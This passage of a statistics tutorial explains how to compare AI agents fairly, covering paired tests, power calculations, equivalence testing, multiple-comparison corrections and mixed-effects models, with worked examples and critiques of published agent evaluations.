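The three numbers in the bracket are the numbers of ways 12 tosses can produce zero, one or two heads, and the factor of 2 is there because either agent could have led. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05. An unpaired test on the same two scores gives a *p* of about 0.07.

The exact test is overcautious when there are few disagreements. Even if all of five disagreements favor one agent, *p* is 2/32, or 0.06, so a study needs at least six to reach significance. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated that with 10 to 30 pairs, the test finds a difference between equally good alternatives in only 0.9% of cases on average, although the rule allows 5%. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed.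 In the example with 12 disagreements, that probability is 66/4096, and *p* falls to 0.022. The mid-*p* test's false-positive rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined. They advise against ever reporting the exact test, but this is a bit harsh, because a result that passes it is, if anything, stronger than it looks. Kotawala found that with 500 tasks, all versions of the test had false-positive rates close to 5%.

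The 2 × 2 table can also help check published numbers. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports acceptance rates of 9.5%, 9.5% and 21.4% for three research agents, and finds no significant difference between any two of them on 70 shared prompts. It also reports that the disagreements were evenly split for every pair. But an even split means that both agents had the same acceptance rate on the shared prompts, which contradicts the reported rates of 9.5% and 21.4%. Also, 9.5% of 70 isn't a whole number, so the rates and the test probably cover different sets of results.

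### Graded scores and repeated runs

McNemar's test requires a single pass or fail result for each agent on each task. When there is partial credit or several runs, researchers can average each agent's results on each task and analyze the differences between the two agents' averages. In the next example, each agent attempts each of six tasks five times.

| Task | Trained agent | Prompted agent | Difference |
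|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | +40 points |
| B | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | +20 |
| C | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| D | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | +20 |
| E | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −20 |
| F | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | +40 |

The average difference is 27 points. A permutation test assumes that the two agents are interchangeable, so each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Six differences have 2⁶, or 64, possible combinations of signs. Eight of the 64 give an average at least 27 points away from zero, so *p* is 8/64, or 0.125. With more tasks, a program tries a random sample of combinations instead of all of them. The *evalci* library (Chandrahas, 2026) switches to random sampling above 12 tasks. For single pass-or-fail runs, the permutation test gives the same result as McNemar's exact test.

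Treating the 30 runs per agent as 30 separate tasks and comparing 23 successes with 15 would give a *p* of about 0.03.

The paired bootstrap gives an interval for the difference by resampling whole tasks, keeping both agents' results for each task together. Here the interval runs from about 7 to 43 points. It excludes zero, although the permutation test gave only weak evidence of a difference, because the bootstrap produces intervals that are too narrow with so few tasks. An interval based on the *t* distribution, which allows for the small number of tasks, runs from −2 to 55 points. The bootstrap is more useful with a hundred tasks or more, and for measures that aren't simple averages. Jarmak recommends recalculating such measures in full on every resample, and warns against choosing which pairs to include after seeing the results.

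If tasks share a source, the program should flip or resample whole sources. Kotawala compared two neighboring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The models were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to detect the gap. But the lead was concentrated in particular subjects, so detecting it required 13,621 questions, more than the test contains. A trained agent may well have this kind of lead if its training covered only some of the subjects.

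### How many tasks a comparison needs

The power of a study is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For that, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, because 1.96 are needed for significance and another 0.84 ensure that four out of five estimates clear that bar. If the agents' success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the gap between them is δ, the number of tasks per agent in an unpaired study is

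*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / δ²

Telling 50% from 60% takes 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 tasks per agent. For a paired study in which the agents disagree on a share *D* of the tasks, the formula is

*n* = (1.96 × √*D* + 0.84 × √(*D* − δ²))² / δ²

If the two agents' outcomes differ on 20% of the tasks, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 155 shared tasks, or 310 runs in total, compared with 770 in the unpaired study.

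| True gap | Unpaired, tasks per agent | Paired, 40% disagreement | Paired, 20% | Paired, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,562 | 1,254 | 626 | 312 |
| 10 points | 385 | 312 | 155 | 77 |
| 20 points | 91 | 77 | 37 | Impossible |

The unpaired figures assume that one agent succeeds half the time. If two such agents succeeded independently of each other, they would disagree on about half of the tasks, and pairing would not reduce the number of tasks needed. The disagreement rate has to come from a pilot study or earlier results. The gap in success rates used for planning should be the smallest one that would matter, rather than the gap seen in the pilot.

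Many agent studies have about 30 tasks. With 30 unpaired tasks per agent and success rates near 50%, the smallest gap that a study can detect 80% of the time is 2.8 × √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30), or about 36 points. Thirty tasks are still too few when both agents run on the same ones. If the agents disagree on 20% of tasks, 30 shared tasks give six disagreements on average, which is the fewest that can produce a significant result in McNemar's exact test. Even if the better agent won every disagreement, the study would have at least six only 57% of the time.

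Repeated runs help when much of the noise comes from the agents themselves. Miller's version of the formula is

*n* = 2.8² × (ω² + σ²_A / *K*_A + σ²_B / *K*_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the agents' true success rates, σ²_A and σ²_B are their within-task variances, and *K*_A and *K*_B are the numbers of runs per task. In Miller's example with 198 tasks, going from one run per task to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More runs don't reduce ω², which is above zero if the agents are good at different tasks. The formula applies to a fixed prompt and checkpoint, so a claim about typical prompts or training runs needs more data than the formula gives.

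### Small studies exaggerate

A study with low power usually misses a real difference, and when it does find one, the estimate is too large. Suppose the true gap is 10 points and each agent attempts 30 separate tasks. The standard error of the difference is about 12.8 points, so an observed gap is significant only if it is more than 25 points, and an accurate estimate of 10 points would not be significant.

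| Tasks per agent | Power | Smallest significant gap | Average significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12% | 25 points | 31 points |
| 100 | 30% | 14 | 18 |
| 385 | 80% | 7 | 11 |

With 30 tasks, the significant results overstate the gap threefold on average, and about one in 40 of them favors the wrong agent. If journals and company blogs mostly publish significant results, readers will usually see gaps of around 30 points. A follow-up study planned around a 30-point gap will also be too small.

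Results from *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Attia, Diab and Solorio, 2026) show how this can happen. Attia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on explanations of Arabic poems and tested it three times on 150 idioms, shuffling the answer options differently each time. Accuracy rose by 10.0, 8.0 and 2.7 points, an average of 6.9. Only the 10-point gain was significant (*p* = 0.008). If they had run only that test, they would have reported a gain almost 50% larger than the average. Instead, they averaged over all three tests and all four of their models, which gave a gain of 2.3 points with an interval from 0.4 to 4.3.

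### Twelve machine-learning tasks

*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) compares a small trained model with much larger prompted ones on 12 tasks from MLE-bench. MLE-bench is a collection of 75 contests from the website Kaggle in which an agent writes a program that learns from data, for example to recognize plant diseases in photos. The trained agent was Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights. The prompted agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B in a harness called AIDE. Yang and colleagues report that the trained model did best on eight of the 12 tasks, but in their table it has the best score on only seven.

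A sign test counts wins and ignores their size. If two agents were equally good, each task would be a coin toss, and 8 or more wins in 12 for either side would happen 39% of the time. With seven wins, *p* is 0.77. By this test, the headline result is no evidence of a difference, but a coin toss is an unfair standard because the trained model had to beat the best of several rivals on each task, which is much harder than beating any one of them. If it were only as good as each of the three large models, it would come first on about three tasks in 12, and on seven or more only 1.4% of the time.

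Head-to-head counts from the table are easier to interpret. The large models sometimes failed to produce a valid entry, so the table below shows the results first with these failures counted as losses and then with them left out.

| Rival | Wins–losses for the trained model | *p* | Without invalid entries | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9–3 | 0.15 | 8–3 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o, 100 hours per task | 8–3, one tie | 0.23 | 7–3, one tie | 0.34 |
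| Llama 3.1 405B | 10–2 | 0.04 | 7–2 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 12–0 | 0.0005 | 12–0 | 0.0005 |

Training clearly improved the small model on these tasks. The evidence that it beat the large models is much weaker, and the one significant result depends on how invalid entries are counted. Treating them as losses is reasonable, since a user would have nothing to submit. But the harness may have caused them. In a contest on detecting insults, all three large models failed in the AIDE harness, while GPT-4o produced valid entries in two others.

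The sign test ignores the size of each win, so it loses information when some wins are large. Yang and colleagues calculate that the trained model scored 22% better than Claude on average. A permutation test on the percentage differences, for the 11 tasks where both have a score, gives *p* = 0.035. This result appears stronger than the sign test's, but it depends on the choice of scale. In the plant-disease contest, Claude scored 0.990 and the trained model 0.970. The difference is 2% of the score, yet the trained model was three times as far from a perfect score as Claude. The twelve contests have different scoring rules and no natural common scale, so the sign test is the safer choice here despite its low power.

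How the study produced the scores matters more than any of these *p*-values. Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each contest for one to three days, using the official grader's score on the test data as the reward. The published score is the best of 128 programs, as scored by the same grader. The agent was therefore trained on the test data, and picking the best program inflated its score further. The large models' scores came from the original MLE-bench runs. Yang and colleagues reran only Claude, for a chart of progress over time. They chose the 12 tasks because the small model could already produce a valid entry for them, so the results don't extend to the other 63. The study does show that a tiny model can get very good at a contest if it can try thousands of programs and be trained on their grades.

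### Showing that two agents are about equal

A *p* of 0.39 doesn't mean that two agents are equally good. A study with 30 tasks will usually find no significant difference even between agents that are 10 points apart.

Papers often claim that a cheap trained model equals an expensive prompted one when their scores are close. *AceGRPO* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 134 machine-learning contests and tested it on 22 others from MLE-bench, a cleaner design than training on the test contests. The model won medals in 51.5% of its attempts and GPT-5.2 in 56.1%, or 34 medals against 37 with three attempts per contest. The paper describes this as matching GPT-5.2's level but doesn't state how large a gap would still count as a match.

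An equivalence test requires researchers to choose such a margin in advance. If a difference of less than 10 points wouldn't change anyone's decision, the margin is 10 points. Researchers then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the trained agent is at least 10 points worse and one to rule out that it is at least 10 points better. Both tests reject at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −10 and +10. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has its 5% error on one side only.

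*AceGRPO* reports averages but not how much the difference between the two agents varies from contest to contest. If the standard deviation of that difference were 40 points, which is plausible for three attempts each, the standard error over 22 contests would be 40/√22, or about 8.5 points. The 90% interval would then run from about 19 points worse than GPT-5.2 to 10 points better for the trained model, so the study would show neither a difference nor equivalence. Establishing equivalence within 10 points with 80% power would take about 137 contests, even if the two agents were exactly equal. A 5-point margin would take about 550.

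A company that wants to replace an expensive agent with a cheap one only has to rule out that the cheap one is much worse. It can therefore run just one of the two tests, called a non-inferiority test.

On a very large benchmark, two agents can be significantly different and still equivalent. In Kotawala's example, the open models Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. One version of McNemar's test gave a *p* of 0.049 and another gave 0.054, so whether the gap was significant depended on the formula. With either formula, the 90% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8 points, and few users would notice a difference that small.

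### Many comparisons at once

A study that compares ten prompts with five checkpoints makes 50 comparisons. If all the agents were equally good, two or three comparisons would be significant at the 5% level on average. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/50, the next smallest with 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

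Only the 12–0 result against the untrained model remains significant when Holm's method is applied to the four head-to-head counts from the machine-learning study. The result against Llama has a *p* of 0.04, which is above the threshold of 0.05/3, or about 0.017.

Chandrahas used Holm's method on a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Nine models form 36 pairs, eight of them neighbors in the ranking. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors were not significant after the correction:

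| Higher score | Lower score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 points |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 |

Each of the three gaps would have a *p* of about 0.02 to 0.03 if tested alone. They are not significant here only because the ranking implies so many comparisons. A researcher could call the gap between Claude and GPT-4o significant only if they had planned to make just that comparison before seeing the results.

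The models' answers to individual questions weren't public, so Chandrahas used an unpaired test. Chandrahas argues that a paired test could only have found fewer doubtful gaps. That would probably be true if the questions were independent, but they are grouped by subject. MMLU-Pro was too small to reliably separate four of the nine pairs of neighboring models in its top ten, and that number rose to six when Kotawala accounted for the grouping.

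With 40 comparisons, a Bonferroni correction roughly doubles the number of tasks needed for the same power. It is often better to name one main comparison in advance, such as the chosen prompt against the chosen checkpoint, and present the others as exploratory. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as *p* drops below 0.05 also produces more false positives. Kotawala calculates that a test that stays valid under constant checking needs about twice as many questions on MMLU-Pro.

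### The probability that one agent is better

A *p*-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no difference, but people choosing an agent usually want the probability that one is better, which Bayesian methods provide. Suppose one agent solves 12 of 20 tasks and another solves 14 of 20 different tasks. With the neutral prior, their success rates have the posteriors Beta(13, 9) and Beta(15, 7). A program draws a rate from each posterior thousands of times and counts how often the second is higher, which is about 74% of the time. That is enough to justify choosing the second agent if both cost the same and someone has to choose today, but it would be weak support for a published claim.

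For the paired example, where ten of the twelve disagreements favoured the trained agent, the same approach gives a 98.9% probability that the trained agent is better. If switching agents is only worthwhile for a gain of at least 5 points, the probability of a gain that large is about 95%.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons with 3 to 100 questions. On small tests, all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried contained the true difference less often than intended, while the Bayesian ones came close to the intended rate. As in their simulations of single scores, they drew the true rates from the Bayesian method's own prior, which gave that method an advantage.

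With few tasks, the prior visibly affects the answer. Under the neutral prior, the trained model's nine wins and three losses against Claude give a 95% probability that the trained model would win more than half of such contests. A sceptic who expected a fairly even match, with a prior worth five earlier wins and five losses, would get 91%. Both figures seem far more convincing than the sign test's *p* of 0.15, although all three come from the same 12 results. Much of the difference arises because the sign test also counts equally lopsided results in Claude's favor. The Bayesian calculation also makes no allowance for the wins the trained model got by practising on the test data.

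## A full comparison worked through with numbers

Suppose a company has dozens of offices, and each office will either write its own prompt for a general language model or fine-tune its own agent to handle customer requests. The company wants to know which approach solves more requests on average. It therefore needs to estimate the difference between the share of all requests solved by the average training run and the share solved by the average prompt. This estimate will vary by chance with the prompts, training seeds and requests sampled, and from one run to the next.

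### Adding up the variances

If every prompt and every trained agent attempts the same tasks, the variance of the estimated gap is approximately

σ²ₚᵣₒₘₚₜ / *P* + σ²ₛₑₑd / *S* + σ²gₐₚ / *N* + σ²ᵣᵤₙ / *R*₁ + σ²ᵣᵤₙ / *R*₂

Here *P* is the number of prompts, *S* the number of training seeds and *N* the number of tasks. *R*₁ is the total number of runs by the prompted agents, and *R*₂ is the total number by the trained agents. The third term uses the variance across tasks of the true gap between the two kinds of agent.

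The company estimates from its pilot study that the standard deviation is 5 points between prompts, 8 between training seeds, 30 for the per-task gap between trained and prompted agents, and 40 for a single run. With a standard deviation of 30 for the gap, the trained agents might lead by 40 points on some tasks and trail by 20 on others. An agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time has a run-to-run standard deviation of 40 points.

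The first design has one prompt, three training seeds, 20 tasks and five runs of each combination. That makes 100 runs of the language model and 300 of the trained agents:

25/1 + 64/3 + 900/20 + 1,600/100 + 1,600/300 = 25 + 21.3 + 45 + 16 + 5.3 = 112.7

The standard error is 10.6 points, the square root of the variance. Treating all 400 runs as independent tasks would give only about 5.8 points if both kinds of agent succeed about half the time.

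Unlimited runs would remove only the last two terms and lower the standard error to 9.6. The company can get the same improvement without any additional runs by using five prompts and running each once per task. The table shows this step and two more. The detectable gap is 2.8 standard errors, which corresponds to 80% power.

| Design | Prompts | Seeds | Tasks | Runs, prompted + trained | Standard error | Detectable gap | Cost |
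|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 20 | 100 + 300 | 10.6 points | 30 points | $2,380 |
| More prompts | 5 | 3 | 20 | 100 + 300 | 9.6 | 27 | $2,580 |
| Twice the tasks | 5 | 3 | 40 | 200 + 600 | 7.7 | 22 | $3,710 |
| More seeds | 5 | 10 | 40 | 200 + 2,000 | 6.5 | 18 | $6,650 |

The assumed costs are $50 for writing a prompt, $50 for preparing a task, $400 for a training run, $1 for a run of the language model and $0.10 for a run of a trained agent.

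The formula leaves out interactions. A prompt may suit some tasks and not others, and a training run may turn out well on refunds but badly on address changes. If each of these two interactions had a standard deviation of 20 points, the first design's standard error would be 11.8 instead of 10.6, and the second design's would be 10.2 instead of 9.6. Using several prompts would therefore help more than the table suggests. The formula also treats the language model and the harness as fixed, so it doesn't cover claims about other models.

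### Spending a fixed budget

The last step in the table costs $2,940 and lowers the standard error by only 1.2 points, so the company should check whether the money would do more elsewhere. One more unit of a source (a prompt, a seed or a task) reduces the variance by about σ²/*n*², where *n* is the number it already has. Dividing by the unit's cost *c* gives the reduction per dollar. The budget is best spent when this figure is the same for every source, which happens when

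*n* is proportional to σ / √*c*

This is 30/√50, or 4.2, for tasks, 0.7 for prompts and 0.4 for training seeds. The company should therefore have about 11 tasks and two prompts for every training seed. This calculation ignores the cost of the runs themselves, which is small here.

A design with nine prompts, six seeds and 60 tasks comes close to these proportions. Running each prompt once on each task, and each trained agent five times on each task, costs $6,570. The standard error is 5.7 points and the detectable gap is 16 points, so this design is cheaper and more precise than the one with ten seeds.

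Different prices would change the answer. If the company had only 40 suitable requests, adding seeds would be one of the few ways left to improve the comparison. The cost also rises quickly as the gap to be detected shrinks. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 16 prompts, 15 seeds and 140 tasks, and cost about $17,000.

### One published gap, three standard errors

A published standard error may cover only some of these terms. On 104 booking tasks, Milletarì and Kundu report that reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model's success rate from 53.4% to 62.7%, a gap of 9.3 ± 1.1 points. Run noise alone, calculated from their figures for 20 attempts per task, comes to the same 1.1 points. The same calculation reproduces the published standard errors for the retail and banking tasks.

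The standard error of 1.1 points is therefore right for a claim about these 104 tasks and this trained model. If the true gain varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for booking tasks in general would be √(20²/104 + 1.1²), or 2.2 points, which is still small enough for the gap to be clear.

A claim about the training method must also account for the variation between training runs. If that spread is 8 points, the company's figure, the standard error would be 8.3 and the 95% interval would include zero. If the spread is 1 point, which is closer to what several studies of fine-tuned language models found, the standard error would be 2.5.

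### A model that estimates the parts

The company took its four standard deviations from a pilot. A mixed-effects model can estimate them from the study's own data, together with the gap. For one run, it can take this form:

score = β₀ + β₁*x* + *Tᵢ* + *xDᵢ* + (1 − *x*)*Pⱼ* + *xSₖ* + *e*

Here *x* is 0 for a prompted agent and 1 for a trained one. β₀ is the average score of the prompted agents, and β₁ is the gap the company wants to estimate. *Tᵢ* is how much easier or harder task *i* is than average, and *Dᵢ* is how much the gap on that task differs from β₁. *Pⱼ* and *Sₖ* are the effects of prompt *j* and training seed *k*, and *e* is run noise.

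Suppose β₀ is 52 and β₁ is 16. A task is 20 points harder than average but favors trained agents by an additional 10 points, and one trained agent is 5 points worse than average. The model predicts that this agent will solve the task in 52 + 16 − 20 + 10 − 5 = 53% of its runs.

β₀ and β₁ are fixed effects, which would be the same if someone repeated the study. The effects of tasks, prompts and seeds are random effects, because a repeat would draw new ones from the same populations. The software mainly estimates how widely each population varies. If all the offices were going to share one prompt, that prompt would be fixed, and the model would not need *Pⱼ*.

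For pass-or-fail results, researchers usually apply the equation to the log-odds of success, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. Statisticians call this version a generalized linear mixed model. Its standard deviations are in log-odds, so you can't use them directly in the variance formula above.

*Dᵢ* is easy to forget because the model already has a term for task difficulty. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) used simulations to show that leaving out such terms can produce "catastrophically high" rates of false positives. Without *Dᵢ*, the model treats variation in the gap from task to task as run noise, which shrinks with every additional run. For the company's design with ten seeds, the standard error would be about 4.5 points instead of 6.5.

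### The words in Clark's experiments

Psychologists argued about a similar mistake half a century ago. In a typical language experiment, people see strings of letters and decide as quickly as they can whether each is a word. Researchers might then compare reaction times for two kinds of words. The usual analysis allowed for differences between people but treated the words as a fixed set, so a few unusual words could make the two kinds seem to differ.

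In 1973, Herbert Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. As Barr and colleagues explain, Clark argued that words have their own peculiarities, just as participants do, and that a claim about words in general has to allow for both. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, reports simulations in which tests that allowed for only one of the two could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at at least ten times the intended rate.

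Clark proposed a test that accounted for variation across both people and words, but many researchers thought it was too cautious. Instead, they ran one test across people and another across words, and trusted a result if both were significant. Barr and colleagues found that this rule also gives too many false positives when the effect varies across people and words. A mixed-effects model accounts for both kinds of variation in a single analysis.

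In comparisons of agents, tasks and prompts correspond to the words in the studies Clark criticized. Researchers who run one prompt thousands of times make the same mistake if they draw conclusions about prompted agents in general.

### Three seeds or two prompts

A mixed-effects model can't estimate the spread of a population well from two or three members. The company's first design has three trained agents with 100 runs each. Their averages vary because of real differences between the agents, with a variance of 64, and run noise, with a variance of 16. To estimate the real differences, the model subtracts 16 from the observed variance of the averages. In about 18% of such studies, the observed variance is 16 or less, so the model estimates that training seeds make no difference. In one study in 40, it estimates the standard deviation between seeds at about 17 points or more, although the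 true value is 8.

Splitting the company's 100 runs between two prompts would be worse, because the statistical model would estimate the prompt variance as zero in about 55% of studies. With a single prompt, the model can't separate the prompt's effect from the average of the prompted agents.

How many groups are enough is partly a matter of custom. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, report rules of thumb of five to eight groups in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology, and know of no systematic study that supports any of them. They simulated plants growing on two to eight mountains and tested whether temperature affected height. They recommend starting with a mixed-effects model whatever the number of groups, and treating the groups as fixed if the model estimates a variance of zero. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random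 effects*, is also fairly tolerant of small numbers. In Gomes's simulations, having few groups made the variance hard to estimate but had little influence on the fixed effects.

This reassurance doesn't carry over well to agents. Each mountain has both warm and cool places, so a mountain where all plants grow tall doesn't distort the effect of temperature. But every training seed belongs only to the trained side, so a lucky seed widens the gap. Treating the three seeds as fixed is valid, but the result then applies only to those three trained agents, not to the training method.

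The company can instead use the seed variance from its pilot or from similar projects. It can also put a prior on the variance, so that the analysis covers a range of plausible values even when the three scores happen to agree. The result will then depend noticeably on the prior, so the company should try at least one other prior.

Few seeds also widen the interval because they make the variance estimates less certain. If the company estimates the variances from the study's data, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 2.2 with three seeds and 40 tasks, and to about 2.05 with six seeds and 60 tasks.

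### HiBayES on real data

The UK's AI Security Institute has published software for mixed-effects models with priors. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) first tests it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Claude scored 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, which is closer to the reasoning score mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The software estimated the overall score at about 66%, midway between the two scores.

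This example doesn't show much advantage for HiBayES over simpler methods. Averaging the two percentages also gives 66%, and the ordinary 95% intervals, 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, are almost the same as those from HiBayES. Luettgau and colleagues say that the usual error bars are much narrower than theirs, but they compare bars of one standard error with 95% intervals.

The priors would matter more in a small study. HiBayES estimates each subject's score partly from the scores for other subjects, which pulls the estimates together when there is little data. In this example, the expected difference between subjects under the prior was roughly 0.1 in log-odds, but coding and reasoning differed by about 1.8. The thousands of answers easily outweighed the prior, though twenty per subject might not have.

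The second data set is closer to a comparison of agents. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, usually ten times per task, and varied how much two of them reasoned. They collected 11,650 results. On most tasks, the success rate was either 0% or 100%.

A statistical model that gave each combination of language model, task and reasoning level its own success rate predicted the results better than one that only added separate effects. This is evidence that interactions like those missing from the company's formula matter in practice. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

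Their rule for calling two models equivalent is unsafe, because it requires only that one model's interval lie entirely inside the other's. By that rule, an agent with an interval of 45% to 55% would be equivalent to one with an interval of 30% to 70%, though the second might be 15 points better. The company should compare the interval for the difference between the two agents with a margin set in advance.

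A later study that also uses HiBayES, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared four ways of computing uncertainty. As the amount of data changed, the hierarchical model's estimate of the effect of reasoning was four times as stable as the estimate from a bootstrap that resampled groups. This stability is useful when runs are expensive, but a strong prior also makes estimates stable, even when they are wrong.

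### NIST's 22 language models

Keller and colleagues used generalized linear mixed models to analyze the results of 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, shows the intervals for GPQA-Diamond. For accuracy on similar questions in general, the mixed models gave about the same scores as simple averages but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, which can be only partly checked against the data.

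Some pairs of language models differed significantly on the fixed set of questions but not on the wider population of similar questions. In the company's formula, the term 900/*N* belongs in the sum only when the comparison is about the wider population.

Two sets of questions with the same average score can also need different designs. A group of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. On a fixed budget, additional questions would therefore help more with the table problems, while repeated runs would be more useful for the logic questions.

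The mixed models also estimated each question's difficulty, and these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. A company that wants a balanced mix of easy and hard tasks should therefore use pilot runs as well as its employees' impressions.

### The plan and the report

Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) point out in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* that most power formulas don't cover studies that sample both participants and materials. So the company can check its plan by simulation. A program generates invented scores from the model's equation with a true gap of 16 points, analyzes them as planned, and repeats this a thousand times. The share of significant results estimates the power. The simulation also shows how often the analysis fails because a variance comes out as zero.

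The company then writes down its plan before the main runs:

- The claim is about the average gap between this training method and office-written prompts for this one language model, over customer requests of the past year.
- Nine employees from different offices each write one prompt. The company trains six agents with different seeds and draws 60 requests at random, none of which anyone has used for training or tuning.
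- Each prompt gets one run per request, and each trained agent gets five.
- The last checkpoint of each training run goes to the test. Time-outs and invalid actions count as failures, and only runs that fail because of a server crash get a rerun.
- The analysis uses the full mixed-effects model, including *Dᵢ*. If the seed variance comes out as zero, the company uses the pilot's 8 points.
- Nobody looks at the scores until all the runs are finished.

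Suppose the trained agents then solve 68% of the requests and the prompted agents 52%, and the standard deviations match the pilot's. The report should state at least the following:

- The gap is 16 points, with a 95% interval from 4 to 28 that covers variation in prompts, training seeds, requests and runs, but not the choice of language model.
- The study used nine prompts, six seeds, 60 requests, 540 runs of prompted agents and 1,800 runs of trained ones.
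- The estimated standard deviations are 5, 8, 30 and 40 points, which lets other researchers plan their own studies.
- The average score of every prompt and every trained agent appears separately, so that readers can see whether one of them drives the result.
- The appendix contains the full prompts, the model version, the harness, the temperature, the dates of the runs, the equation of the statistical model, and the time and money that each side spent on tuning.
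- The company lists every excluded run and every departure from the plan, with the reason.
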